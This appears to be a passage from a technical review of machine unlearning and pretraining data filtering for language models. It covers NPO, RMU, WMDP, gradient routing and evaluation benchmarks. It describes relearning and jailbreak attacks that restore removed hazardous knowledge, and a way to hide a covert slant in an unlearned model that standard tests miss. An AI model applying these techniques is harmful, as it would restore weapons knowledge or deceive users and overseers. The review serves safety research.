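The 0.05 threshold is also lenient when the forget set is small. A p-value above it means only that the test found no difference, and differences are harder to detect with the 40 questions that cover 1% of the authors. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) reports a forget quality of 0.24 for gradient ascent at 1%, which counts as success, but 0.004 at 5% and less than one in a million at 10%.

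Developers usually try to limit the collapse by adding a retain term to the loss. In one version, called gradient difference, the developer trains normally on retained text while running gradient ascent on the forget set. Another version penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the old and new models' predictions on retained text. Either can slow the collapse, but the forget loss still has no lower bound, so it keeps changing the weights. The forget and retain terms can also pull the weights in opposite directions. One remedy described in *SoK* rescales their gradients to the same length before combining them, so that neither dominates.

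### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues replaced the forget loss itself. They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) keeps only the rejected answer, which is the text to forget:

L_NPO = (2/β) · E[log(1 + r^β)], where r = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

π_ref is the probability under the model as it was before unlearning, so r starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. β is a positive setting. The loss can't go below zero, and its gradient is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by a weight:

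W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. So the push nearly disappears once the model is much less likely to produce the forget text. A smaller β delays this. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.77 when the answer is a hundredth as likely, and as β approaches 0, the method becomes gradient ascent.

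Zhang and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, gradient ascent moves the weights a distance proportional to the number of steps, while NPO moves them a distance that grows only logarithmically. The proof doesn't cover language models, for which the evidence is experimental. When the model had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that passed the forget-quality threshold and kept most of the model's utility. After they tuned the weight of the retain term, it also passed the threshold at 50% and 90%.

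Adding the retain term also improved forgetting. Forget quality rose as Zhang and colleagues increased the term's weight from 0 to 2, then fell as they raised it to 5. They suspect that the retained examples preserve the form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. A retrained model behaves similarly, giving a fluent but wrong answer when asked about an author who was not in its training data.

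Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found two weaknesses in NPO, both caused by measuring progress against the old model. At the beginning r is 1 for every example, so the weight is also 1, and NPO acts like gradient ascent just when the damage can start. The ratio also doesn't show how well the model knew each answer. Suppose one memorized answer starts with a probability of 0.9 and another, barely known, starts at 0.01. When both have fallen to a tenth of their starting values, NPO gives them the same weight, although the first is still 90 times as likely.

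Their method, SimNPO, drops the old model from the loss and uses the answer's own probability, adjusted for its length |y| in tokens:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−(β/|y|) · log π(y|x))]

σ is the S-shaped function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Between two answers of equal length, the push is now stronger on the one that is still more likely. Short answers also get a stronger push than long ones, because Fan and colleagues had found them harder to unlearn with NPO. They compared the methods on Llama-2-7B-chat with 5% of the TOFU authors to forget. The last column shows how closely the model's answers about the remaining invented authors matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

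| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Match on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO with retain term | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO does almost as well as retraining in the first two columns, but much worse in the last. The model's answers about authors it was supposed to remember matched the correct ones only about half as well as before. The utility score partly hides this loss because it also averages in scores on real authors and world facts, which hardly changed. A later section discusses this kind of damage.

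SimNPO also doesn't reliably remove the right amount. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles or the Harry Potter books, Fan and colleagues scored each model's answers to questions about the text to be forgotten. On the books, a retrained model scored 28.9 out of 100 and SimNPO scored 0, so SimNPO had removed more than retraining would. On the news, the retrained model scored 33.3 and SimNPO scored 44.8, so SimNPO had removed too little.

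### What to answer instead

NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of the old answer without training the model to give a new one. The model can then produce nonsense, which makes it less useful and may also show outsiders which subjects it was trained to forget. One fix is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to every question from the forget set, but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tend to give the same reply to common-sense questions.

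Mekala and colleagues used made-up answers that fit the question. Their method, AltPO, works in three steps:

1. Give the model each question and answer from the forget set, and ask it for several plausible answers with different facts.
2. Train it with DPO, with a made-up answer as the preferred one and the true answer as the rejected one.
3. Add the usual retain term.

GPT-4o mini also judged whether each model's answers to the forget questions were sensible and consistent with the question. When the models had to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, 86% of AltPO's answers passed, compared with 65% for a method that trained the model to say it didn't know and 20% for NPO. The standard scores did not show this difference. NPO's forget quality was 0.68, close to AltPO's 0.74, because that measure is based on the probabilities of prepared sentences rather than on what the model writes.

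Training a model to give plausible made-up answers is more suitable when the subject is a fictional author than a real person. Someone who asks a company to erase their data may object if its chatbot then makes up a different birthplace for them. Partly for this reason, Mekala and colleagues train the model on several made-up answers per question, so that it isn't confident in any of them and a separate filter could block uncertain replies. They don't test such a filter.

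Other methods train the model to match a chosen set of token probabilities instead of a written answer. In the simplest version that Qiu and colleagues describe, every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. A more careful version replaces the names in the text to be forgotten with unrelated names and trains the model to match the resulting predictions, which contain general knowledge but nothing about the original subject.

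### Misdirecting the model's activations

A developer who wants to remove knowledge of bioweapons can't list every question and answer that might matter. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, instead changed how the model processes text about hazardous subjects. A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Their method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), distorts the activations on hazardous text and limits changes to them on other text.

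Its forget text consists of biology papers and of documents about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub. The retain text is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The developer chooses one layer, draws a random direction u of length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout. Training then minimizes the sum of two losses:

L_forget = E[average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²]

L_retain = E[average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²]

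Here, h(t) is the chosen layer's activations for token t, h₀(t) is what the original model would have produced, and c sets how far to push the activations. The first loss moves the activations on forget text towards the random direction and makes them larger. The second, weighted by α, keeps the activations on retain text close to the original model's. Training changes only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the enlarged activations. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, the forget loss has a minimum, so it stops pushing the activations once they equal c·u.

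RMU does poorly at preserving a model's performance on harmless text that resembles the forget set. An introductory lesson on viruses looks more like the forgotten papers than like a typical Wikipedia article, so the retain loss does little to protect it. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing to address this, but RMU worked better without those texts. The researchers instead chose retain text on clearly different subjects so that the model wouldn't relearn what it had just lost.

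### The WMDP benchmark

To measure the result, Li and colleagues created the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), about 1,270 are on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions from scenarios of how an attacker might proceed, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the set tests closely related knowledge, such as the components of a cyberweapon.

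Li and colleagues tested RMU on three of the strongest open models of their sizes at the time. They left out chemistry because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU. MMLU tests general knowledge across many academic subjects. Guessing gives 25% on WMDP.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
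|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU was a large improvement in 2024. On Zephyr-7B, an earlier method that included gradient ascent reduced the biology score only to 59.5, while MMLU fell to 44.7 and a 10-point rating of conversation quality fell from 7.33 to 1.00. RMU lowered the conversation rating only to 7.10.

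The small MMLU losses are averages over many subjects. Scores held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to the forget text. Li and colleagues proposed giving vetted researchers access to the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. This would help a virologist at an approved institution more than a student outside one.

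The low WMDP scores seem to extend beyond the published questions. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on them was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU. However, the biology forget text came from the papers that the question writers had used, so the training and the test covered largely the same material.

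It was less clear whether the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned models' activations did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. An automated jailbreak got the original Yi-34B to answer two hazardous questions within 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But the jailbreak was tested on only those two questions, and Li and colleagues wrote that changing three layers may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They also excluded attackers who can train the model further, reasoning that a company serving a closed model can apply unlearning last. A later section covers stronger attacks on RMU and the other methods.

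### Side behaviours

The random direction in RMU has a safety role of its own. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Beyond forgetting*, 2026) replaced it with a direction that represents a concept. To find the direction for truthfulness, they trained a simple classifier to tell the model's activations on true answers from those on false ones, and used the classifier's weights as the direction. They then made the model unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge by adding this direction to the activations on forget text.

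With this direction, the model forgot roughly as well as with a random one, but its performance on unrelated tasks also changed. Zephyr-7B's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 39.0% to 44.9%, while a random direction left it at 38.4%. A direction running from negative to positive sentiment had a larger effect. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B labeled 82.5% of negative film reviews as negative. After unlearning with the sentiment direction, it labeled 43.9% as negative and another 44.9% as positive. With a random direction, it still labeled 77.1% as negative.

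The forget set contained no film reviews. A developer who tests an unlearned model only on hazardous questions and general knowledge would miss the change, because both scores looked normal for a model after RMU. Somebody could use this to publish a model as safer while giving it a hidden slant. Dang and colleagues mention the risk of misuse, but they also suggest that a developer could choose a direction that makes the model more truthful as it forgets.

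They also prove that a random direction is very unlikely to line up with any given concept, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most directions are nearly at right angles to that concept. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely. Li and colleagues drew every entry of u between 0 and 1, which makes all such vectors point in roughly similar directions, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the original RMU.

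### Changing only the prompt

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change what the model reads. In-context unlearning (ICUL) adds an input x₀ to every query, so the answer comes from π(y|x, x₀) instead of π(y|x). For a model that sorts film reviews, x₀ might include the review to forget with the opposite label, followed by other reviews with their correct labels. Soft prompting for unlearning (SPUL) uses a short series of trained vectors instead of readable text. *SoK* also describes systems that keep the forget data in a searchable database. When a question matches an entry, the system adds an instruction to treat that information as confidential.

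These methods take little compute, and some of them work for customers who can reach a model only through its provider's interface. Removing the extra input restores the original model, so the methods can't cause the permanent damage that gradient ascent does, but they also offer no protection once someone has the weights. The database makes privacy worse because the company has to keep a searchable copy of what it was asked to delete. Prompt changes make more sense for a company that serves a closed model and only needs to keep certain answers from its users.

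*SoK* classifies prompt methods as suppression, which restricts what a model outputs but may leave the knowledge inside it. It puts RMU in the same group, even though RMU changes the model's weights. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove knowledge, but the survey cites growing evidence that they too may only suppress it in practice.

### A method built to withstand relearning

If the knowledge is still in the model, a little further training may bring it back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why this *relearning* is so easy. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on text it was meant to forget and found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Relearning reversed much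 less of the change along the many minor directions.

A simplified analysis, which treats the model as nearly linear, gives the share of the change along direction k that relearning reverses:

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

σ_k² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c here is a positive constant unrelated to the one in RMU. If one direction has a hundredth of another's variance, it needs a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. By the time an attacker has reversed 95% of the change along the larger one, only about 3% has come back along the smaller one.

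Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the forget loss. MCU is an add-on to other methods, and Xiao and colleagues combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers at right angles to their original values. They also tested it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient instead of from the loss.

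To simulate an attack, they made the model unlearn a set of cybersecurity facts from WMDP, retrained it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the two parts to overlap as little as possible, so a correct answer suggests that old knowledge came back. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
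| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

After relearning, RMU alone lost almost all of its effect, and adding MCU hardly helped. The best combination stayed at 31.6% and lowered the MMLU score by 0.4 points. Avoiding the dominant directions seems to help, but most of the improvement came from CIR, the older way of doing it. CIR lowered the relearned score of MLP Breaking by 18.6 points, and MCU lowered it by another 5.6.

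RMU also lowered the MMLU score by 12.3 points here, compared with 1 to 2 points in 2024. The two results aren't directly comparable because the model, the retain text and the selection of questions all differed, but they suggest that the small drop in 2024 may not carry over to other models and set-ups. Under the formula, relearning can still restore the minor directions if training goes on long enough. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't reliably reconstruct them even then, because the relearning signals along those directions tend to cancel out. That argument matters most for models with downloadable weights, whose users can train them for as long as they can pay for the computing.

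## Training models so that dangerous knowledge can be left out or taken out

All the methods described so far for language models try to remove dangerous knowledge that a model already has, and further training often brings it back. This is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. Their developers can't monitor what people do with the copies or recall them. Some researchers therefore change *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. They either remove the dangerous documents beforehand or confine what the model learns from them to weights that they can delete afterwards.

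Training a model on filtered data is in effect the same as retraining it without the unwanted data, except that the developer does it before anyone asks for a deletion. If the filter found everything, the model has nothing to unlearn.

### Filtering the documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that never learned the hazardous biology in the WMDP questions. Their collection held over 400 million documents, far too many for a large language model to check, so they built a cheaper filter with two stages:

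1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology. There are about 6,000 of them, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from one of the groups behind the work. A plain text search then approves every document that contains fewer than two of the terms, which is about 91% of the total.
2. A small classifier, trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text, scores the rest. The filter drops the documents that score above a threshold.

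Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with more specialized text in a final stage of 50 billion. Their strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document that the text search catches, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter does the same in the main stage but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it dropped 4.96%. Both filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to match the unfiltered model's amount of training.

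Scores on WMDP can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 25% in the first two columns.

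| Training data | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.0 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

Filtering brought the score on hazardous knowledge close to chance when the model couldn't compare the answers, and removed little general knowledge. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improved the model. The unfiltered model was weak to begin with, since O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it got half of the original WMDP biology questions right.

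### How long the ignorance lasts

To simulate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. For comparison, they applied *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, much as RMU does, to the unfiltered model. A small amount of the same training undid the circuit breaking. Training on Wikipedia text also undid it, but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

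The attack ran for 10,000 steps, many more than earlier tests, but took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together. That cost would stop most amateurs, but probably not a well-funded group with its own biologists.

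A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but with the right abstract in the prompt they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A chatbot with a search engine could find such text itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who first trained the model further and then supplied the text.

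O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is that easy to find, the attacker could search for it without the model. This is convincing for single facts, but less so when the attacker needs help understanding a paper or combining several. A company that serves a closed model could even benefit from the weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research only for vetted users.

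The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge by adding papers that a language model had rewritten to contain errors. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

Filtering training data seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Earlier research found that removing toxic text could make a model easier to prompt into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text, because neither requires precise knowledge, while a laboratory technique appears in only a few documents.

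Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of the pretraining data, and the score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a third of the way to chance. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

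### The trouble with labels

A filter depends on accurate labels. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model, and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. But when they used it to double-check a cheaper classifier's decisions, the resulting model answered hazardous questions slightly more accurately than one trained without any filter. This may be because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic test documents.

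Sensitive passages also appear in documents that are mostly about something else. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional quotations, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They therefore filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. In one version, the model receives the flagged tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaces them.

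Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. These were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve biology. They measured the effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. To match their largest model, it would need about a thirtieth of that model's computing after document filtering, and less than a 7,000th after filtering individual tokens by replacing them. These ratios make the gap look bigger than it is, because prediction errors shrink slowly as computing grows. But the advantage of token filtering holds up. In models with 521 million parameters, it did less harm to biology for the same loss of medicine.

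The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model needs to know about a subject to refuse questions about it. Models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

### Reserving a part of the network

Another way to deal with missed documents is to let the model learn from everything but control which weights do the learning. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced this idea. In its simplest form, it adds one factor to the ordinary training step:

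w_new = w − η · m(x) · g(w, x)

The mask m(x) has an entry for every weight. An entry of 1 lets that weight learn from the record x, and an entry of 0 leaves it unchanged. Cloud and colleagues applied their masks to activations, which also disturbs what the earlier layers learn. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the mask directly on the weights, as in the formula, and called their version *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). They reserve a small part of each layer for the target domain and divide the training text into three groups:

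- Text labelled as belonging to the domain changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the usual way.

At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

Training dangerous knowledge into reserved weights, which can later be deleted, is worthwhile only if some labels are missing, because otherwise developers could delete all the dangerous documents before training. Suppose a model learns the number 12 from virology texts and predicts it by adding two weights, one reserved and one in the main network. Both weights start at 0, and half the texts are labelled. A labelled text moves only the reserved weight, while an unlabelled text moves both equally, so with small steps the reserved weight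 moves twice as far. Learning stops when the reserved weight reaches 8 and the main weight reaches 4, since they then add up to 12. Deleting the reserved weight leaves the model with 4. If developers instead filtered out the labelled texts, the main weight would train on the unlabelled half until it reached 12.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect *absorption*. Once the reserved part can predict a kind of text, training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. They saw this when they assigned the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's activations. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became closely associated with the same dimension, although nobody had labelled them.

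The main test of gradient routing used a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, with stories about trees and forests as the forget set. Gradient routing removed more than filtering did when some of those stories lacked labels, but filtering was the most resistant to retraining when all of them were labeled. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text it routed.

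The early method was rough when Cloud and colleagues tested it on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved part raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model at first lost more of what it was supposed to keep. Brief training on web text repaired most of the damage. After a further attempt to restore the biology knowledge with two hazardous examples, the error was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on web text. The removal was selective by then, but most of its initial effect on biology was gone.

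### What SGTM achieved

Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more precisely by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They hid the labels of 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the main network. A model trained on data filtered by label would have learned from all the unlabelled Spanish. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but all of these models are tiny.

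A more realistic test of SGTM used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text, and one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer were reserved for biology. The test compared SGTM with two data filters, one that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM removed more biology knowledge than either filter for the same performance on other subjects.

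But the model also got slightly worse at general topics, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures). The filtered models got slightly better at these topics because they used the saved training steps on other articles. All these comparisons use prediction error, since models of this size can't answer hazardous questions well enough to test.

Shilov and colleagues then trained the models on biology again, until each predicted it as well as a model that had never lost it. This took 350 steps after SGTM, or 92 million tokens of biology, which was seven times the 50 steps needed after RMU. It also took 350 steps after strict filtering, and 325 after the weaker filter. Part of SGTM's small lead over the weaker filter may come from the SGTM model being slightly worse overall. When the researchers stopped training a weakly filtered model early to match the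 SGTM model's general performance, the two relearned biology in much the same way towards the end.

### Several modules from one training run

A company might want to offer virology to a vetted laboratory, cybersecurity to a bank, and neither to the public. With filtering, it would have to train a separate model for each combination. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get all of them from a single run. Their method from July 2026, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive domain to every layer, next to a large core:

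h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

Here h_in and h_out are the activations entering and leaving this part of the layer, E_i is the module for domain i, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. On a virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training updates the module on every such text but updates the core on only some of them, half in one experiment. Updating the core on more of them makes the complete model better at virology but makes virology harder to remove. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without one.

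Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. With at most one module on, the model matched five separately filtered models while using a fifth of the computing. The modules also worked when all were switched on together, so the four could give 16 combinations.

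GRAM's advantage over filtering was greatest when half of the text had no labels. Roland and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge by comparing each model with an ordinary model partway through its training. With its modules off, GRAM predicted text from the removed domains as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through, compared with 85% for the filtered models. Both figures are high partly because much of any virology paper is ordinary English.

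They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and the gap between removed and retained abilities widened as the models grew. That gap is measured against an ordinary model of the same size, however, and Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the domain it was meant to keep, which the researchers attribute to their settings. Their simulated attacker had about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*, so they tested resistance against a much weaker attack.

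A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. The developer trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each domain with a standard technique called LoRA. The add-ons interfered with one another when several were active at once, and, like filtering, they did worse when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues caution that LoRA may also do worse with more domain data than they used. On the evidence so far, a company that has good labels and needs only one add-on at a time has little reason to prefer GRAM.

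### The price of deciding early

All these methods require the developer to choose what to remove before training. If a new danger comes to light a year later, the model has no module for it, so the developer must train again or use one of the less durable methods on the finished model. The same applies when a person asks for their data to be erased. A badly chosen filter is also expensive, because its full effect shows only after a model has trained on the filtered data.

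Models also lose some useful knowledge close to the target. In the Wikipedia experiment, dropping only the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filters mainly damaged knowledge of harmless chemistry and biology. Finer labels, as in token filtering, reduce the damage, but they can't help where the same knowledge has both harmless and dangerous uses.

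GRAM makes this loss reversible, but only for users the company trusts. The vetted access that Li and colleagues proposed for RMU has the same drawback. The company would also have to protect the module from theft, which it wouldn't have to do if it had filtered the data.

### What developers have released

Some developers filter the pretraining data of released models. OpenAI reports that for gpt-oss, its open-weight models from 2025, it removed harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that the company cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI describes its data filtering for GPT-5 in more general terms. It mentions reducing personal information and using classifiers against harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors.

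Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use basic filtering for safety, but this doesn't always cover weapons knowledge. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed personal data and sexual content, and plan to add detection tailored to individual harms later. Outsiders also can't tell how well the filters work. EleutherAI complained in 2025 that developers who reported filtering didn't describe their methods, say how much data they removed, or give a precise measure of the effect on the model's abilities.

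Removable modules are at an earlier stage, and as of July 2026 Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models. Roland and colleagues expect that to take considerable engineering. They don't yet know whether the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot would keep the modules separate from the core.

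## Testing whether data or knowledge is gone

An unlearned model can pass one test and fail another, because testers mean different things by "forgotten". Some check whether the model behaves like one retrained without the forget set. Others check whether its outputs reveal that a particular record was in the training data, or try to extract the forgotten information. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse every question about a former customer. Nobody can get her address from it. But a retrained model would say that it doesn't know her, or make something up, so the refusal reveals that the company once had her data.

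The test that matters most depends on why someone wanted the data removed. If an addiction clinic trains a model on its patients' records, a former patient is harmed as soon as anyone can tell that her record was in the training data, even if they learn nothing else from it. A developer who removes knowledge of pathogens has little reason to care whether outsiders can tell which papers the model learned from, as long as they can't recover the contents.

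### Comparing the model with a retrained one

TOFU, the benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, allows this comparison because researchers can train a reference model without the forgotten ones. They calculate forget quality in three steps:

1. For each question about a forgotten author, take a reworded version of the correct answer and several wrong answers in the same form. Record how probable the model finds each one, as an average per token so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.
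2. Divide the average for the wrong answers by the figure for the right one. The result is the *truth ratio*.
3. Compare the unlearned model's truth ratios with the retrained model's, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The p-value of this test is the forget quality.

Suppose a model gives an author's correct birthplace a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.3 on average. The truth ratio is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability. A model that was never trained on data about the author will usually give the answers similar probabilities, so its ratio will be closer to 1.

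The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the point where the two sets of ratios differ most. If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.8, but only 35% of the retrained model's are, the gap there is 25 percentage points. For the p-value to drop below the 0.05 threshold, the largest gap has to exceed about 30 points with the 40 questions about two authors, but only about 10 points with the 400 questions about 20 authors. A model whose largest gap is 25 points would pass on the small forget set and fail on the large one.

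The test also doesn't account for which ratio belongs to which question. If unlearning leaves one author's ratios too low and another's too high, the two sets of ratios can still match overall, even though neither author's ratios match those of a retrained model.

MUSE (machine unlearning six-way evaluation), the benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, is broader. Three of its six criteria concern forgetting: whether the model can continue a forgotten passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the contents, and whether it reveals that the passage was in its training data. The other three cover general performance, larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. The news articles are BBC stories from after August 2023, and the base model, Llama-2-7B, was released before then. Researchers can therefore train a reference model without the articles,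 as with TOFU.

### Detecting that a record was used

*Membership inference* means telling from a model's outputs whether a record was in its training data. To check unlearning, a tester gets an unlearned model and a record that is equally likely to come from the forget set or from data the model never saw, and has to guess which. If the unlearning were perfect, even the best tester would be right only 50% of the time.

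Most early tests used one rule for all records, for example that high confidence in the right label means the model once trained on the picture. Such a rule can miss a lot when unlearning affects records differently. Suppose models that never saw picture A give its correct label a probability of about 73%, while models that unlearned it give 95%. For picture B, unlearning pushed the confidence too low, so the numbers are reversed. Across both pictures, the unlearned and unseen scores look identical, so no single cut-off does better than guessing. A tester who used a separate rule for each picture would do well on both.

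In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built U-LiRA, a test of whether unlearned data is gone. They trained 256 small image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. From each classifier they made 40 unlearned models, each unlearning a different set of 200 pictures from one class, for a total of 10,240. They used half of these models to work out the test's rules and applied the rules to the other half.

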